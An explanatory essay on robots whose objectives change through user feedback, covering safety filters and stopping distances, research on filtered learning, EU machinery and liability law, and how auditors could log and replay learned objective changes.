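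4. If no nearby action is acceptable, the filter switches to a fallback, usually braking to a stop.

Some filters skip the third step and go straight to the fallback. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, describe both versions for a mobile robot. Their gentler version tries a library of simple actions and keeps those that satisfy

margin after the action ≥ (1 − γ) × best margin available now

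The margin is the closest the robot would come to a forbidden state on its predicted path. If γ is 0.2, an action has to keep at least 80% of the best available margin, which means 40 centimetres when the best is 50, and 4 when the best is 5. The filter picks the acceptable action closest to the proposed one, so the robot slows down gradually as it approaches a forbidden state.

The safety check does not use the robot's objective, so it applies equally to movements caused by exploration, a misread push, or an objective weight distorted by a bored child's feedback.

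### When users teach the robot to hurry

The filter's prediction still depends on how the robot moves, and feedback can change that. For a robot on wheels,

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

A robot base that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 metres to stop. Suppose the residents of a care home keep complaining that their soup arrives cold, and the robot learns to move at 2 m/s. It now needs 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres, more than three times the distance. The filter must therefore start acting much farther from people, even though the complaints were not about safety.

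A filter that uses the robot's current speed makes this adjustment automatically. If the engineers had instead simplified the rule to "brake when someone is within half a metre", it would have left 5 centimetres to spare at the original speed. Once complaints about soup had raised the speed to 2 m/s, the same rule would fail, because the robot would cover 40 of those 50 centimetres before its brakes acted and hit the person at about 1.9 m/s.

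The formula also works in reverse and gives the highest speed from which the robot can still stop in time.

| Gap to a person standing still | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 1.4 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.6 m/s |
| 0.45 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0.6 m/s |

A filter that follows this table lets the robot move quickly down an empty corridor and slows it near people, so the residents get most of what they asked for.

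Even a correct formula can give an unsafe gap if its inputs are wrong. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, they cover 1.2 metres while it stops from 2 m/s, so the safe gap grows from 1.4 to 2.6 metres. If users have also taught the robot to carry full bowls, hard braking could throw hot soup at someone. Braking more gently, at 1 m/s², increases the safe gap for a stationary person from 1.4 to 2.4 metres. Someone therefore has to recheck the filter's assumptions after every update, including those that seem to affect only what the robot carries.

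### Does a filter make the robot worse at its job?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that a safety filter need not reduce the performance a robot eventually reaches, though engineers have often assumed that it does. If the policy isn't designed for the filter, it may keep proposing forbidden actions, and the robot jerks back and forth as the filter overrules them.

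The proof concerns a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if harm would become unavoidable afterwards. The filter can be treated as part of the world, so that the robot proposes actions and the world carries out the filtered versions. Because the filter leaves safe actions alone, every safe way of doing the task is still available, while the unsafe ways are not. The best policy in this filtered world is therefore the best safe policy in the real one, so a learning method that would normally find the best policy will find the best safe policy when the filter is in place.

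The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists and never changes. It also assumes that every training run starts in a state where harm is still avoidable, and that the rewards and the way the world responds to actions stay the same. The result describes what the robot eventually learns, but puts no limit on how long that takes.

A robot that changes its objective violates the theorem's assumption of fixed rewards, but I think the consequences are limited. The safety guarantee still holds because it covers any sequence of policies, however the robot arrived at them. The robot loses only the performance guarantee, since it has to learn again after each change and may never catch up if its users change their minds often enough. Oh and colleagues add that one filter can serve any number of tasks as long as the robot's dynamics and the forbidden states stay the same. That condition can also fail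 in a home, for example when the robot's brakes wear or someone lays a slippery rug.

Tests of the theory used a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling as fast as possible inside a wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by its fallback, and accepted the action only if the car could then stop safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs of each task. The setting made this easier, because the filter could predict the simulated world accurately and a stopped car was always safe. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than two methods without a filter. With either filter, the car ended up performing at least as well as with those methods.

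In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the proof to two-player contests and tried the method on a real four-legged robot. The robot and a person took turns attacking and defending a line, and the robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. It avoided all three in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender.

In one of their simulated experiments, they added the filter to policies that had trained without it. The share of safe games rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7.4 points, because the policies kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them. A home robot may be in a similar position just after its objective changes. The filter still protects people, but the policy hasn't been trained to pursue the new objective within the filter's limits, so the robot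 may be clumsy for a while.

### Exploring with real objects

Physical experiments on exploration have mostly measured damage to things. Li and colleagues' failure-aware learning begins with a person remotely operating a robot arm for 30 to 60 minutes per task to record successes, escapes from near-failures, and outright failures. The researchers use the recordings to train a task policy, a recovery policy, and a world model that predicts failures.

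During learning, the world model predicts the chance of failure at each of the next few steps and adds these chances up, giving later steps slightly less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, chances of 1%, 2% and 10% over the next three steps add up to 1 + 1.8 + 8.1 = 10.9%. If the total exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead of the task policy. Only the task policy keeps learning. The researchers froze the recovery policy because they had too few examples of failure to improve it safely.

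In tests with a real robot arm, one protection method reduced failures that needed a person's help by an average of 73.1% over 50 training episodes per task, compared with the same learner without protection. The three tasks were pushing a supposedly fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kicking a ball across uneven turf without losing it.

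Li and colleagues also report that performance rose by 11.3%, which matches the protected robot's average gain over its own starting point. The unprotected learner gained about 15% by the same calculation, although it started lower on every task and finished lower on two of the three. The protection clearly reduced damage, but the evidence that it also speeds up learning is weak.

Failures also remained common in four simulated tasks, where the protected robot still failed in roughly 880 to 3,400 episodes during a million steps of practice. That many failures might be tolerable with a plastic puck, but not with a person. The training method is also hard to transfer to people, because someone has to steer the robot into failures to record them. A maker could do that with a dummy or in simulation, but the resulting predictions might not hold for a real toddler.

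### Robots that may fall if they stop

Braking is a good fallback for a robot on wheels, but a walking robot that freezes mid-stride may topple onto the person it was trying to avoid. Some makers choose a more stable fallback. Agility Robotics' new warehouse humanoid, Digit 5, monitors for people and then moves out of the way, stops or sits down, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026).

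A strong shove may leave no time to sit down. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, built a filter that still gives a sensible answer when no safe action exists. One neural network predicts the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot does its best afterwards. A second network adjusts the proposed action, and its training minimises

(size of the adjustment)² + λ × (predicted harm above the allowed level)

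If the proposed action is safe, the second term is zero and the best choice is to make no adjustment. If the proposed action is unsafe but a safe one exists, a large λ pushes the network towards the nearest safe action. If every action leads to harm, the formula favours the least harmful one, so the robot doesn't need a separate emergency mode.

The researchers tested FAITH, a safety filter, on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to follow walking commands without any part of its body entering areas that represented people. Without a filter, only 80.37% of runs were safe. With FAITH, the robot stayed out of these areas in 99.95% of 4,096 runs, failing in about two, and kept 97% of its unfiltered task score. A simpler filter, which treated the robot as a single point that could change speed instantly, was just as safe at its two most cautious settings but kept only 86% to 90% of the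 score. At a less cautious setting, it nearly matched FAITH's score but failed in about 12 runs. FAITH therefore had a small advantage in ordinary walking.

In a harder test, the simulator shoved the robot at the start of each run. FAITH kept it out of the protected areas 85.45% of the time, compared with 84.52% for the best setting of the simpler filter and 21.53% with no filter. Under a strong shove, the robot stopped trying to balance and fell away from the person. Zhang and colleagues did not count a fall as unsafe, which makes sense if the aim is to protect a bystander, but less sense if the robot is supporting a patient's arm when it falls.

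Safety depended heavily on λ, the strength of the penalty. In a simple test, a point moved along a line with the reward placed outside the safe zone, so the objective directly opposed the filter. Every run that could stay safe did so with the full λ, but almost none did with a quarter of it. A learned filter that seems adequate under the factory objective might therefore fail once user feedback has moved the robot's objective closer to the safety limit.

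Zhang and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for the trained filter. They measured how far the robot intruded on people's space but not how hard it would hit them. Their demonstrations on a real humanoid used boxes in place of people and produced no statistics.

### Where the guarantees end

The proofs assume a filter with exact information about which states are dangerous, but a robot in a home has to infer this from its sensors. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis, shows how far a filter that relies on sensors can fall short. A real humanoid walked towards a goal with a blue bin in its way, in ten different arrangements. Without a filter, it hit the bin every time. With a learned filter that used a camera and a laser scanner, it collided in two of the ten, and in one after further training on 157 recorded walks by the real robot. With a filter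 that used only the camera, it collided in eight before the extra training and five after. In simulation, the robot had collided in 30% of trials with the same camera-only filter.

All these tests used the same kind of bin, and Li leaves other obstacles to future work. A home can contain glass doors, trailing cables and people lying on the floor. If the filter fails to recognise an obstacle, it won't stop the robot from driving into it, however carefully the stopping distance was computed.

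Other harms don't involve distance. Suppose a care robot brings a resident a cup containing their neighbour's tablets. The arm moves slowly, keeps clear of everyone and puts the cup down gently, so a filter based on distance, speed and force wouldn't intervene. To prevent this, the robot could compare the label and the resident's identity with the prescription before letting go. If they don't match, it could keep hold of the cup and call a nurse. This check resembles a safety filter, but it depends on correct records and reliable recognition, which the proofs for safety filters don't cover.

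Most filters also assume that doing nothing is safe. A robot that stops for a visitor in the doorway protects the visitor, but if it is bringing someone an asthma inhaler, stopping could be more dangerous than continuing.

### Which limits feedback may change

A filter protects only against the states on its forbidden list, so a designer has to decide whether users can edit that list. In all the filter experiments above, the researchers set the limits and no user changed the robot's objective.

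The strictest option is for the maker to fix the limits. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for eight two-armed robot stations that practised without supervision. AI programs that write and run code controlled the learning. They first set up the task with human feedback, including limits on where the arms could go and how they could move. In the second stage, they could freely rewrite the training method but could not change the limits. Crossing a limit ended the attempt and triggered a reset. The grippers' force was also capped, so they stalled harmlessly after a bad contact. Under these conditions, the robots reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as cutting a zip tie.

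The cap on force is probably the easiest of these protections to trust in a home, because it doesn't require the robot to recognise anything. The limits on space are harder to transfer to homes. Xiao and colleagues knew what each station contained and could choose limits that left room for the task, but the maker of a home robot has to choose them for rooms it has never seen. Ending an attempt after the arm crosses a boundary is fine when the arm is working with a box of pins, but around people the boundary has to be at least the arm's stopping distance away from them.

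A fixed limit can also distort what the robot learns from pushes. Suppose the filter keeps the robot half a metre from a resident who wants it closer and pulls it in every day. Each pull increases the weight the robot gives to closeness, but the filter stops it from coming any nearer, so the resident keeps pulling. If a technician relaxes the filter months later, the accumulated weight will make the robot move as close as the new limit allows. It would be better for the robot to learn nothing from a push towards a forbidden state, and to tell the resident why it won't come closer.

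A second option is to let users tighten limits but not loosen them. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built a system that works this way in effect. A user says something like "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model finds the area in the camera image and draws a box around it, and the system projects the box onto the floor and adds it to the forbidden area:

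new forbidden area = old forbidden area + the area the user described

The system then recomputes which positions and headings would make entering that area unavoidable. It starts from the previous solution, which is faster because most of the floor hasn't changed. If the system misunderstands a sentence, the robot may avoid too much or miss what the user meant, but the mistake can't remove an existing protection.

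A drawback is that the system only adds forbidden areas, so the robot gradually loses access to the home. A spill, for example, stays forbidden after someone has mopped it up. Areas can also be the wrong size. In a simulated home gym, a request to avoid the "floormat and weights" produced a forbidden area 0.83 times the true size, which left part of the mat unprotected. A vaguer phrase for the same corner produced an area about four times too large, which covered most of the room. Reasonable requests can also combine badly. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide reaches the bathroom through a 1.6-metre gap between a bed and a wardrobe. One person asks it to stay half a metre from the bed, which leaves 1.1 metres. Another asks it to stay 0.6 metres from the wardrobe, which leaves half a metre, and the robot no longer fits through.

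Tightening a safety constraint isn't always safe at the moment it happens. If someone says "stay a metre and a half away from me" while the robot is one metre away and moving fast, the robot is already in a forbidden state, but the proof assumes it starts in a safe one. The filter then needs a rule for choosing the least harmful action, as in FAITH. A worker could also shut the robot out of one aisle after another through requests that each seem cautious.

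A third option is to let users set more detailed limits in their own words. In Feng and colleagues' system, a language model turns each spoken rule into a short form with fields for the kind of limit, the object, the distance to keep, and the maximum driving and turning speeds. A nurse could tell a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed, and the model might record a distance of one metre and a maximum speed of 0.3 m/s. If an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another, the model is instructed to ask for clarification. The filter also always enforces the basic collision limits, so a spoken rule can't override them.

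People can read these forms, so a nurse could notice that the model had written down the wrong bed. Because the rules are separate, deleting one should also be easier than undoing a patch of forbidden floor. But the language model has to guess the numbers, and they may not capture what the nurse meant. For example, a robot can pass the bed at 0.3 m/s while its speaker announces a delivery. The rule also has no effect if the camera fails to find the bed. The list of rules has a maximum length, so a robot that serves a ward for years will eventually have to refuse a rule or drop one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can't formally guarantee lasting safety, because it checks only a short way ahead and tests a random sample of possible movements. They also assume that the surroundings don't move, although most of the people on a ward do.

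Different limits suit different rules about who can change them. The maker should fix the caps on force and speed, with the speed cap no higher than the fastest speed at which the brakes have been tested. If users complain that their soup arrives cold, the robot can then speed up only to that cap. The law may settle some cases, depending on whether a limit counts as a safety function. Anyone nearby should be able to make the robot keep a greater distance immediately. Undoing that request should take more than a push, perhaps approval from a named person who can see the list of limits and knows why each was added. If limits expired automatically, the robot would stop avoiding spills that had been cleaned up, but it could also drive through caution tape that was still needed, so it should ask someone before it drops a limit.

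## What product law requires of a machine that keeps learning

A care robot that learns to drive faster because users complain about cold soup is no longer quite the machine that its maker tested. For machinery, European law relies mainly on a check before sale called *conformity assessment*, which shows that a product meets legal safety requirements. The maker lists the machine's hazards, designs protections against them, tests the result, puts the evidence in a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark.

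The maker does all this alone for most machines, but a short list of riskier ones also requires a *notified body*, an independent testing organisation authorised by a government. In the most familiar version of the procedure, the notified body examines the technical file and a sample machine, then issues a certificate valid for up to five years.

Testing one specimen works well for a circular saw, because every saw from the factory resembles the specimen and stays that way apart from wear. Ten thousand coffee robots may also leave the factory identical, but after a month of pushes from users, each has its own weight on laptops in its objective, and a test of the specimen may no longer describe any of them.

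The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It covers warehouse robots and probably most robots in care homes. Its coverage of robots in private homes is less certain, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is presumably such an appliance, but it is unclear whether a $20,000 humanoid is. If it is, the regulation's detailed rules on learning, described below, don't apply to it. The EU's general law on consumer products lists learning functions as a factor in safety, but only in a single line.

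### Which learning robots need an outside assessor

Under the Machinery Regulation, a notified body must assess any separately sold safety component that uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to ensure a safety function. A *safety function* is one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If the maker builds such a system into a machine instead, the notified body must assess only that system.

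Suppose a maker separates the coffee robot's learning from its protection. The robot's weight on laptops changes with every push, while a fixed safety filter that engineers wrote in ordinary code stops the arm before it hits anyone. The regulation doesn't require a notified body to assess this robot, because the part that ensures a safety function doesn't learn. Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation, limits compulsory outside assessment of software to self-evolving systems that ensure safety functions. Unless the robot falls into another listed category, its maker can assess it alone, and its objective can keep changing for years without outside assessment.

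The exemption also usefully encourages makers to put protection where feedback can't change it. But whether it applies depends on how the maker describes the robot in its own risk assessment. The care robot, for example, learned from a carer to stop 1.5 metres from a resident's chair. If the maker counts that distance as protection against falls, the learned objective ensures a safety function and a notified body must assess it. No such assessment is required if the maker calls the distance a convenience, although the resident is just as likely to trip. The maker's description can therefore exclude a notified body that would be well placed to challenge it.

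The exemption is also doubtful for robots whose users can edit the filter. The systems of Santos, Feng and their colleagues turn users' words into rules for the filter, so machine learning helps change the protection after sale. That seems close to what the regulation was meant to cover.

### Whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving

The European Union did not define "self-evolving", and people disagree about whether the term covers networks that learn at the factory and stay fixed afterwards. Metalltechnische Industrie, an Austrian industry association, says in its slides *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026) that fully trained AI falls outside these provisions, citing recital 55. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that a network counts if its behaviour came from machine learning, even if it stopped learning before sale, but cites no authority for this.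 Both have a financial interest in the question, since Intertek's reading would create more certification work for it to sell and more costs for the association's members.

The recitals partly support both the narrow reading, which excludes frozen networks, and the broad one, which includes them. Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that engineers programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network meets the first condition but may not meet the second, because nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense. Recital 54 justifies outside assessment by citing dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, all of which a frozen network can have. The narrow reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "evolving", and the broad one closer to the purpose of the rule.

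Both readings cover a safety function that keeps learning after sale, so for these robots the dispute is mostly about their filters, many of which use a trained network to recognise people or obstacles. On the broad reading, a notified body must assess a frozen network that detects people, but not an objective that changes every week. Fleet learning is hard to classify. If a maker collects pushes, retrains the network and sends out a frozen version each month, every robot's behaviour evolves even though no robot learns in a home.

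Makers will not get a binding answer soon. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, but the minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe the guide as supportive and non-binding. Binding interpretation is up to the EU's Court of Justice. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group endorsed four chapters of the guide on 5 November 2026. None of them deals with AI safety functions, and the drafting group had not fully approved the text on those functions.

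Outside assessment may also be hard. DGUV Forum (2025), a magazine of the German accident insurers, states that classical methods cannot rigorously prove that AI systems are safe, so a notified body may have to rely on weaker evidence than it would for ordinary control software.

### What a robot may not learn

A robot that needs no notified body must still meet the safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, several of which concern learning. The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards from an intended evolution of the robot's behaviour, as far as the maker can foresee them at the time of sale. The maker can easily foresee, for example, that residents will want their soup sooner. The maker must also consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", which by now includes kicking or blocking robots.

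The most important requirement is that, once the maker has set the limits of the control system's safety functions in the risk assessment, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. This expressly applies during the learning phase too. If the soup robot's sensors detect people reliably only a metre ahead, complaints may make it go faster, but the maker must cap its speed at about 1.6 m/s, the fastest from which it can stop within that distance.

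This ban covers the learned objective itself, even when the objective has no safety function. A weight in that objective that makes the arm carry hot coffee lower is plausibly a setting or rule that the machine generated, and it could lead to a scald. It makes no difference whether the weight came from an owner's push, a child's shove or the robot's own update.

Taken literally, "could" might prohibit almost all learning from users, because nearly any change is dangerous in some kitchen. A more workable reading would require the maker to show that the robot stays within the assessed limits whatever it learns. DGUV Test, the accident insurers' testing and certification organisation, uses a narrower principle, that continuously learning systems must not have a dangerous influence on safety functions. This principle would protect the filter but might not cover the low cup of coffee.

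The ban also doesn't cover a robot that has learned to drip coffee on the laptop if the only risk is to the laptop, because Annex III defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health.

Machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy have to meet further requirements, whether or not their learning serves a safety function. They must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". This restricts an arm at a packing station, but the maker of a home humanoid could define the task as housework and the space as the home, which would restrict the robot very little. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Deleting a written rule would clearly meet this requirement. Restoring an earlier version of a network might also meet it, since the correction has to keep the machine safe but doesn't have to remove one particular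 lesson.

Where relevant, these machines must also explain to operators what they are going to do and why. This could make robots that learn from pushes more predictable, but explaining the next movement is less useful to an owner than explaining how a push has changed what the robot will do next week.

The regulation also requires several records.

| Record | How long the maker must keep it available |
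|---|---|
| Safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection |
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
| Evidence of changes to installed software or its configuration | No period given in that requirement |

If the arm scalds someone, the first record should show what the filter detected and decided, but it doesn't have to include the push that lowered the cup three weeks earlier. The third record might include the push, but only if a learned weight counts as part of the software's configuration. Without a record of the push, an investigator could find out why the filter failed to stop the arm without learning why the arm was in that position.

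### What the robot standards add

Makers usually show that they meet such requirements by following harmonised standards. The law presumes that a product that follows them conforms. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, including many in warehouses. Under this standard, engineers specify and then validate the functions for stopping, speed and separation from people, but there is no procedure for approving what a robot learns afterwards.

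ISO 13482 covers personal care robots that are not medical devices. Its 2014 edition requires makers to prevent wrong autonomous decisions from causing unacceptable risk. That requirement applies to learned decisions, but the standard gives no method for testing a decision rule that changes between tests.

Following these standards may therefore not be enough. At its April 2026 meeting, the European Commission said it would attach restrictions to older standards where they don't cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. A year earlier, at the *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), a representative of the European standards bodies said he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. He thought this might be because few machines seem to use AI-based safety systems.

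### When a lesson makes a new machine

If someone changes a machine enough after sale, it needs a new conformity assessment. The Machinery Regulation calls this a *substantial modification*, and a change has to meet all of these conditions:

- The maker did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

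A new weight on laptops does not meet the second condition. The soup robot could meet the last two if it learns to drive at 2 m/s and then needs a longer-range scanner connected to its safety controls. It is harder to decide whether the robot meets the first, because the maker planned for it to learn but may not have foreseen that it would learn to drive at this speed.

If the maker only needs to have planned for the machine to learn, a learned change can never be a substantial modification, and the maker stays responsible under the original assessment. If the maker has to foresee each learned change, responsibility for an unforeseen one passes to whoever carried out the modification. That could be the care home, whose managers may not know the robot has changed. A private owner who modifies a machine for their own use is exempt from the maker's obligations, so nobody may have to do the new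 assessment for a robot in a private home.

The first reading seems better, because the second fits badly with the ban on hazardous learning. A robot that can learn to move at a dangerous speed breached Annex III the day it was sold, and its maker could hardly use that defect to shift responsibility to a customer.

The rule is stricter for safety components that learn. Once a notified body has certified a design, the maker must report every change that may affect conformity and get additional approval for it. A person detector that adjusted itself after each false alarm might need approval several times a day. In practice, this pushes makers to turn off learning in such components.

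### The Digital Omnibus and the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was also due to apply its requirements for "high-risk" systems to AI safety components in machinery. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published on 24 July 2026, left only a few of the Act's articles applying directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III that give a consistent level of protection, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until then, machinery makers may have only the Machinery Regulation's own provisions on learning to follow.

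The argument for the change is that makers would otherwise do the same work twice. A company selling a learning person detector would have had to meet two laws, each with its own requirements for risk management and documentation, and might have needed two assessors. When Ireland asked at the 2025 expert meeting whether machinery and AI would have separate notified bodies, the Commission had no definitive answer. Against this, the AI Act already let makers combine its checks with those they did under product law. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from a German occupational safety commission, describes the machinery amendment as a short-notice change that remained contentious for a long time.

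Trade unions have good grounds to object. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. That duty no longer applies to AI in machinery, and the Commission does not have to include it in the new requirements. A warehouse could therefore install robots with learning safety systems without notifying its workers, although national employment law may still require notice. The Commission will also write the new requirements in delegated acts, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block but not amend.

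One requirement that the Commission must carry over is especially relevant to robots that learn from feedback. Makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the systems' later inputs. A robot creates this risk if it gets its owner used to worse service and then learns from the owner's approval. But the coffee robot would probably not be classed as high-risk. According to the Omnibus, AI intended only for user assistance or convenience does not fulfil a safety function, and the AI Act generally reserves the high-risk class for products that already need an outside assessor.

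### Who pays for a bad lesson

Liability law decides who pays for the accidents that safety law fails to prevent. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's recitals say that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

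A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product was sold. That defence fails if the defect comes from software or updates within the maker's control, including learned behaviour sent through the maker's servers. The position is less clear for learned behaviour that stays on one owner's robot. The maker might argue that the robot was fine until its owner taught it badly. The owner could reply that the robot was defective from the start because it could learn something so dangerous, and the recitals favour this view.

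Suppose a teenager teaches the arm to swing close to people, and it scalds a grandparent. If the robot was defective, the teenager's part in the accident doesn't reduce what the maker owes the grandparent. If the arm scalds the teenager instead, a court may reduce the compensation because the teenager was partly at fault. The directive also covers damage to property, so the owner can claim for a laptop ruined by coffee, unless they used it exclusively for work. A breach of Annex III would also help the person claiming, because courts presume a product defective if it fails mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the risk in question.

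### Approving changes in advance

US medical-device law offers a different way to regulate products that change. Since the end of 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had the power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends, how it will test each one before use, and the risks they bring. The maker can then carry out the changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. FDA guidance allows automatic changes and changes that differ between patients or sites.

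Kim and colleagues use a powered exoskeleton as their example. A plan might let the device adjust its support to each wearer within a tested range, after checks on balance and joint force. A plan that let it learn whatever the wearer prefers would be too vague to verify. The route is also open only to medical devices, which may include a robot that treats or rehabilitates residents but probably not one that brings them water.

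*Marktzugang von kontinuierlich lernenden KI-Systemen in der Medizin*, a paper from the German electrical engineering association VDE, reported that EU law did not then allow makers to market continuously learning AI as a medical device, because the underlying model changes while the product is in use.

The AI Act has a provision similar to the American plans. If a maker specifies in the first assessment how a high-risk system will change as it learns, those changes don't count as substantial modifications. But the Commission is not required to carry this provision over to machinery. Without it, machinery makers can rely only on the condition that a modification is substantial only if they did not foresee or plan it. That condition might protect changes made under a well-documented plan, but it sets no standard for writing one.

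The nearest equivalent in the Machinery Regulation is probably full quality assurance, in which a notified body approves the maker's system for designing, testing and checking its machines. A maker could try to include a procedure for *gated updates*, which are learned changes that take effect only after passing set tests or receiving approval. The notified body would then have to assess changes to that procedure, though perhaps not every update made under it. It would also audit the maker periodically and could visit without warning. Those visits are to the maker's premises, but a robot that learns from being pushed changes while it is in the customer's kitchen.

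## How an auditor could check an objective that keeps changing

An auditor cannot visit ten thousand kitchens every week to find out what each robot has learned. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep improving after delivery, suggests approving each learned change instead, so that "the unit of approval is the update rather than the individual action". A safety filter already checks single actions, and a certificate for the machine as sold covers only its first version. Approving updates would add a check on the changes a robot learns after that version.

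The survey identifies three gaps. Robot-safety standards are written for behaviour that stays fixed after certification and include no clear way to recertify a robot that has changed. Auditors have no agreed method for examining a learned change after it happens. Responsibility for injuries caused by learned behaviour is also unclear, although European liability law now partly settles it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody can assign responsibility without a record of what changed and a standard to judge it by. Keeping the record is probably the easiest first step, because makers can do it without waiting for a standards committee.

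Nobody seems to have audited a robot that changes its objective based on its owner's feedback, so the steps for an audit have to come from several proposals and some arithmetic.

### What to log

The coffee robot in the earlier example loses one point for every metre it travels and *w* points for every metre above the laptop. The owner has pushed the arm away from the laptop twice, and *w* is now 1.0. A third push raises it to 1.5, which is enough to make the robot carry the coffee round the laptop. The log entry could look like this, with invented values.

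| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and task | 3 March, 07:42, carrying coffee to the table |
| Feedback | Push of 12 newtons away from the laptop for 0.8 seconds |
| Person | Owner (camera match, 90% confidence) |
| Interpretation | Length above laptop: 0.30 m on planned path, 0.05 m on wanted path |
| Update rule | Version 7, learning rate 2 |
| Objective before | Version 41, *w* = 1.0 |
| Objective after | Version 42, *w* = 1.5 |
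| Safety filter | Version 3, unchanged |
| Tests | 200 fixed scenes: preferred route changed in 6, no protected ranking reversed |
| Status | Active from 07:43 |
| Fingerprint of previous entry | 9c4e71 |

The interpretation is worth logging separately because robots often misinterpret honest feedback. If the push had also lowered the cup, this row would show it. The robot should also log the pushes it discounted, or an auditor would never find out that it had dismissed pushes from a resident with a tremor forty times.

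In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, which is a short code that software computes from that entry's contents. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) asks for such logs to be kept separate from the robot's current settings, so that a technician can correct the settings without rewriting the history.

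### Replaying the log

To check the entry, an auditor feeds the recorded paths into version 7 of the update rule. The wanted path has 0.25 metres less of its length above the laptop, and the learning rate is 2, so *w* should rise by 0.5, as it did. The auditor can start from the factory settings and repeat this for every entry in order. If the final weights differ from those on the robot, something changed the objective without leaving a record.

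An auditor could also replay the feedback without one person's corrections to see how much they mattered, but the result can mislead because other people's later corrections may have been reactions to their effects. Suppose a teenager's shove lowers *w* from 1.5 to −0.5, and the owner pushes four times to bring it back to 1.5. A replay without the shove still includes those four pushes, which the owner would have had no reason to make, so it ends at 3.5, a value nobody wanted.

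Replay is much harder when corrections retrain a network. The auditor needs the training recordings, the order in which the software used them, and the random numbers it used. In a system like SOP, which trains one network on recordings from ten robots, checking one robot means replaying the recordings from all ten. Comparing saved versions of the network is more realistic.

### Comparing what two objectives prefer

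To measure how much an objective has changed, an auditor can apply the old and new versions to the same routes in a fixed set of test scenes and compare which route each version ranks highest. The change in the weights *w* is a poorer measure, because a small change can switch the route and a large one can leave it the same. For example, doubling every weight changes all the scores without changing the rankings.

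In the first of two scenes, the kitchen is empty and the robot can go over the laptop or round it. In the second, someone is sitting where the detour would go, so the robot can avoid the laptop only by passing close to them. In this example, the objective also subtracts 2 points for every metre travelled within half a metre of a person, and feedback can't change this weight. The route past the person is 1.2 metres long, including 0.2 metres within half a metre of them, so it scores −1.6.

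| Scene and route | *w* = 1.0 | *w* = 1.5 | *w* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty kitchen, over the laptop | −1.30 | −1.45 | −1.75 |
| Empty kitchen, round the laptop | −1.40 | −1.40 | −1.40 |
| Person seated, over the laptop | −1.30 | −1.45 | −1.75 |
| Person seated, close past the person | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.60 |

The third push changes the preferred route in the empty kitchen, as the owner intended, but does not change the route in the other scene. Two more pushes would raise *w* to 2.5, and the robot would then carry hot coffee close to someone to protect a laptop. An owner who corrects the robot only in an empty kitchen would have no reason to expect this.

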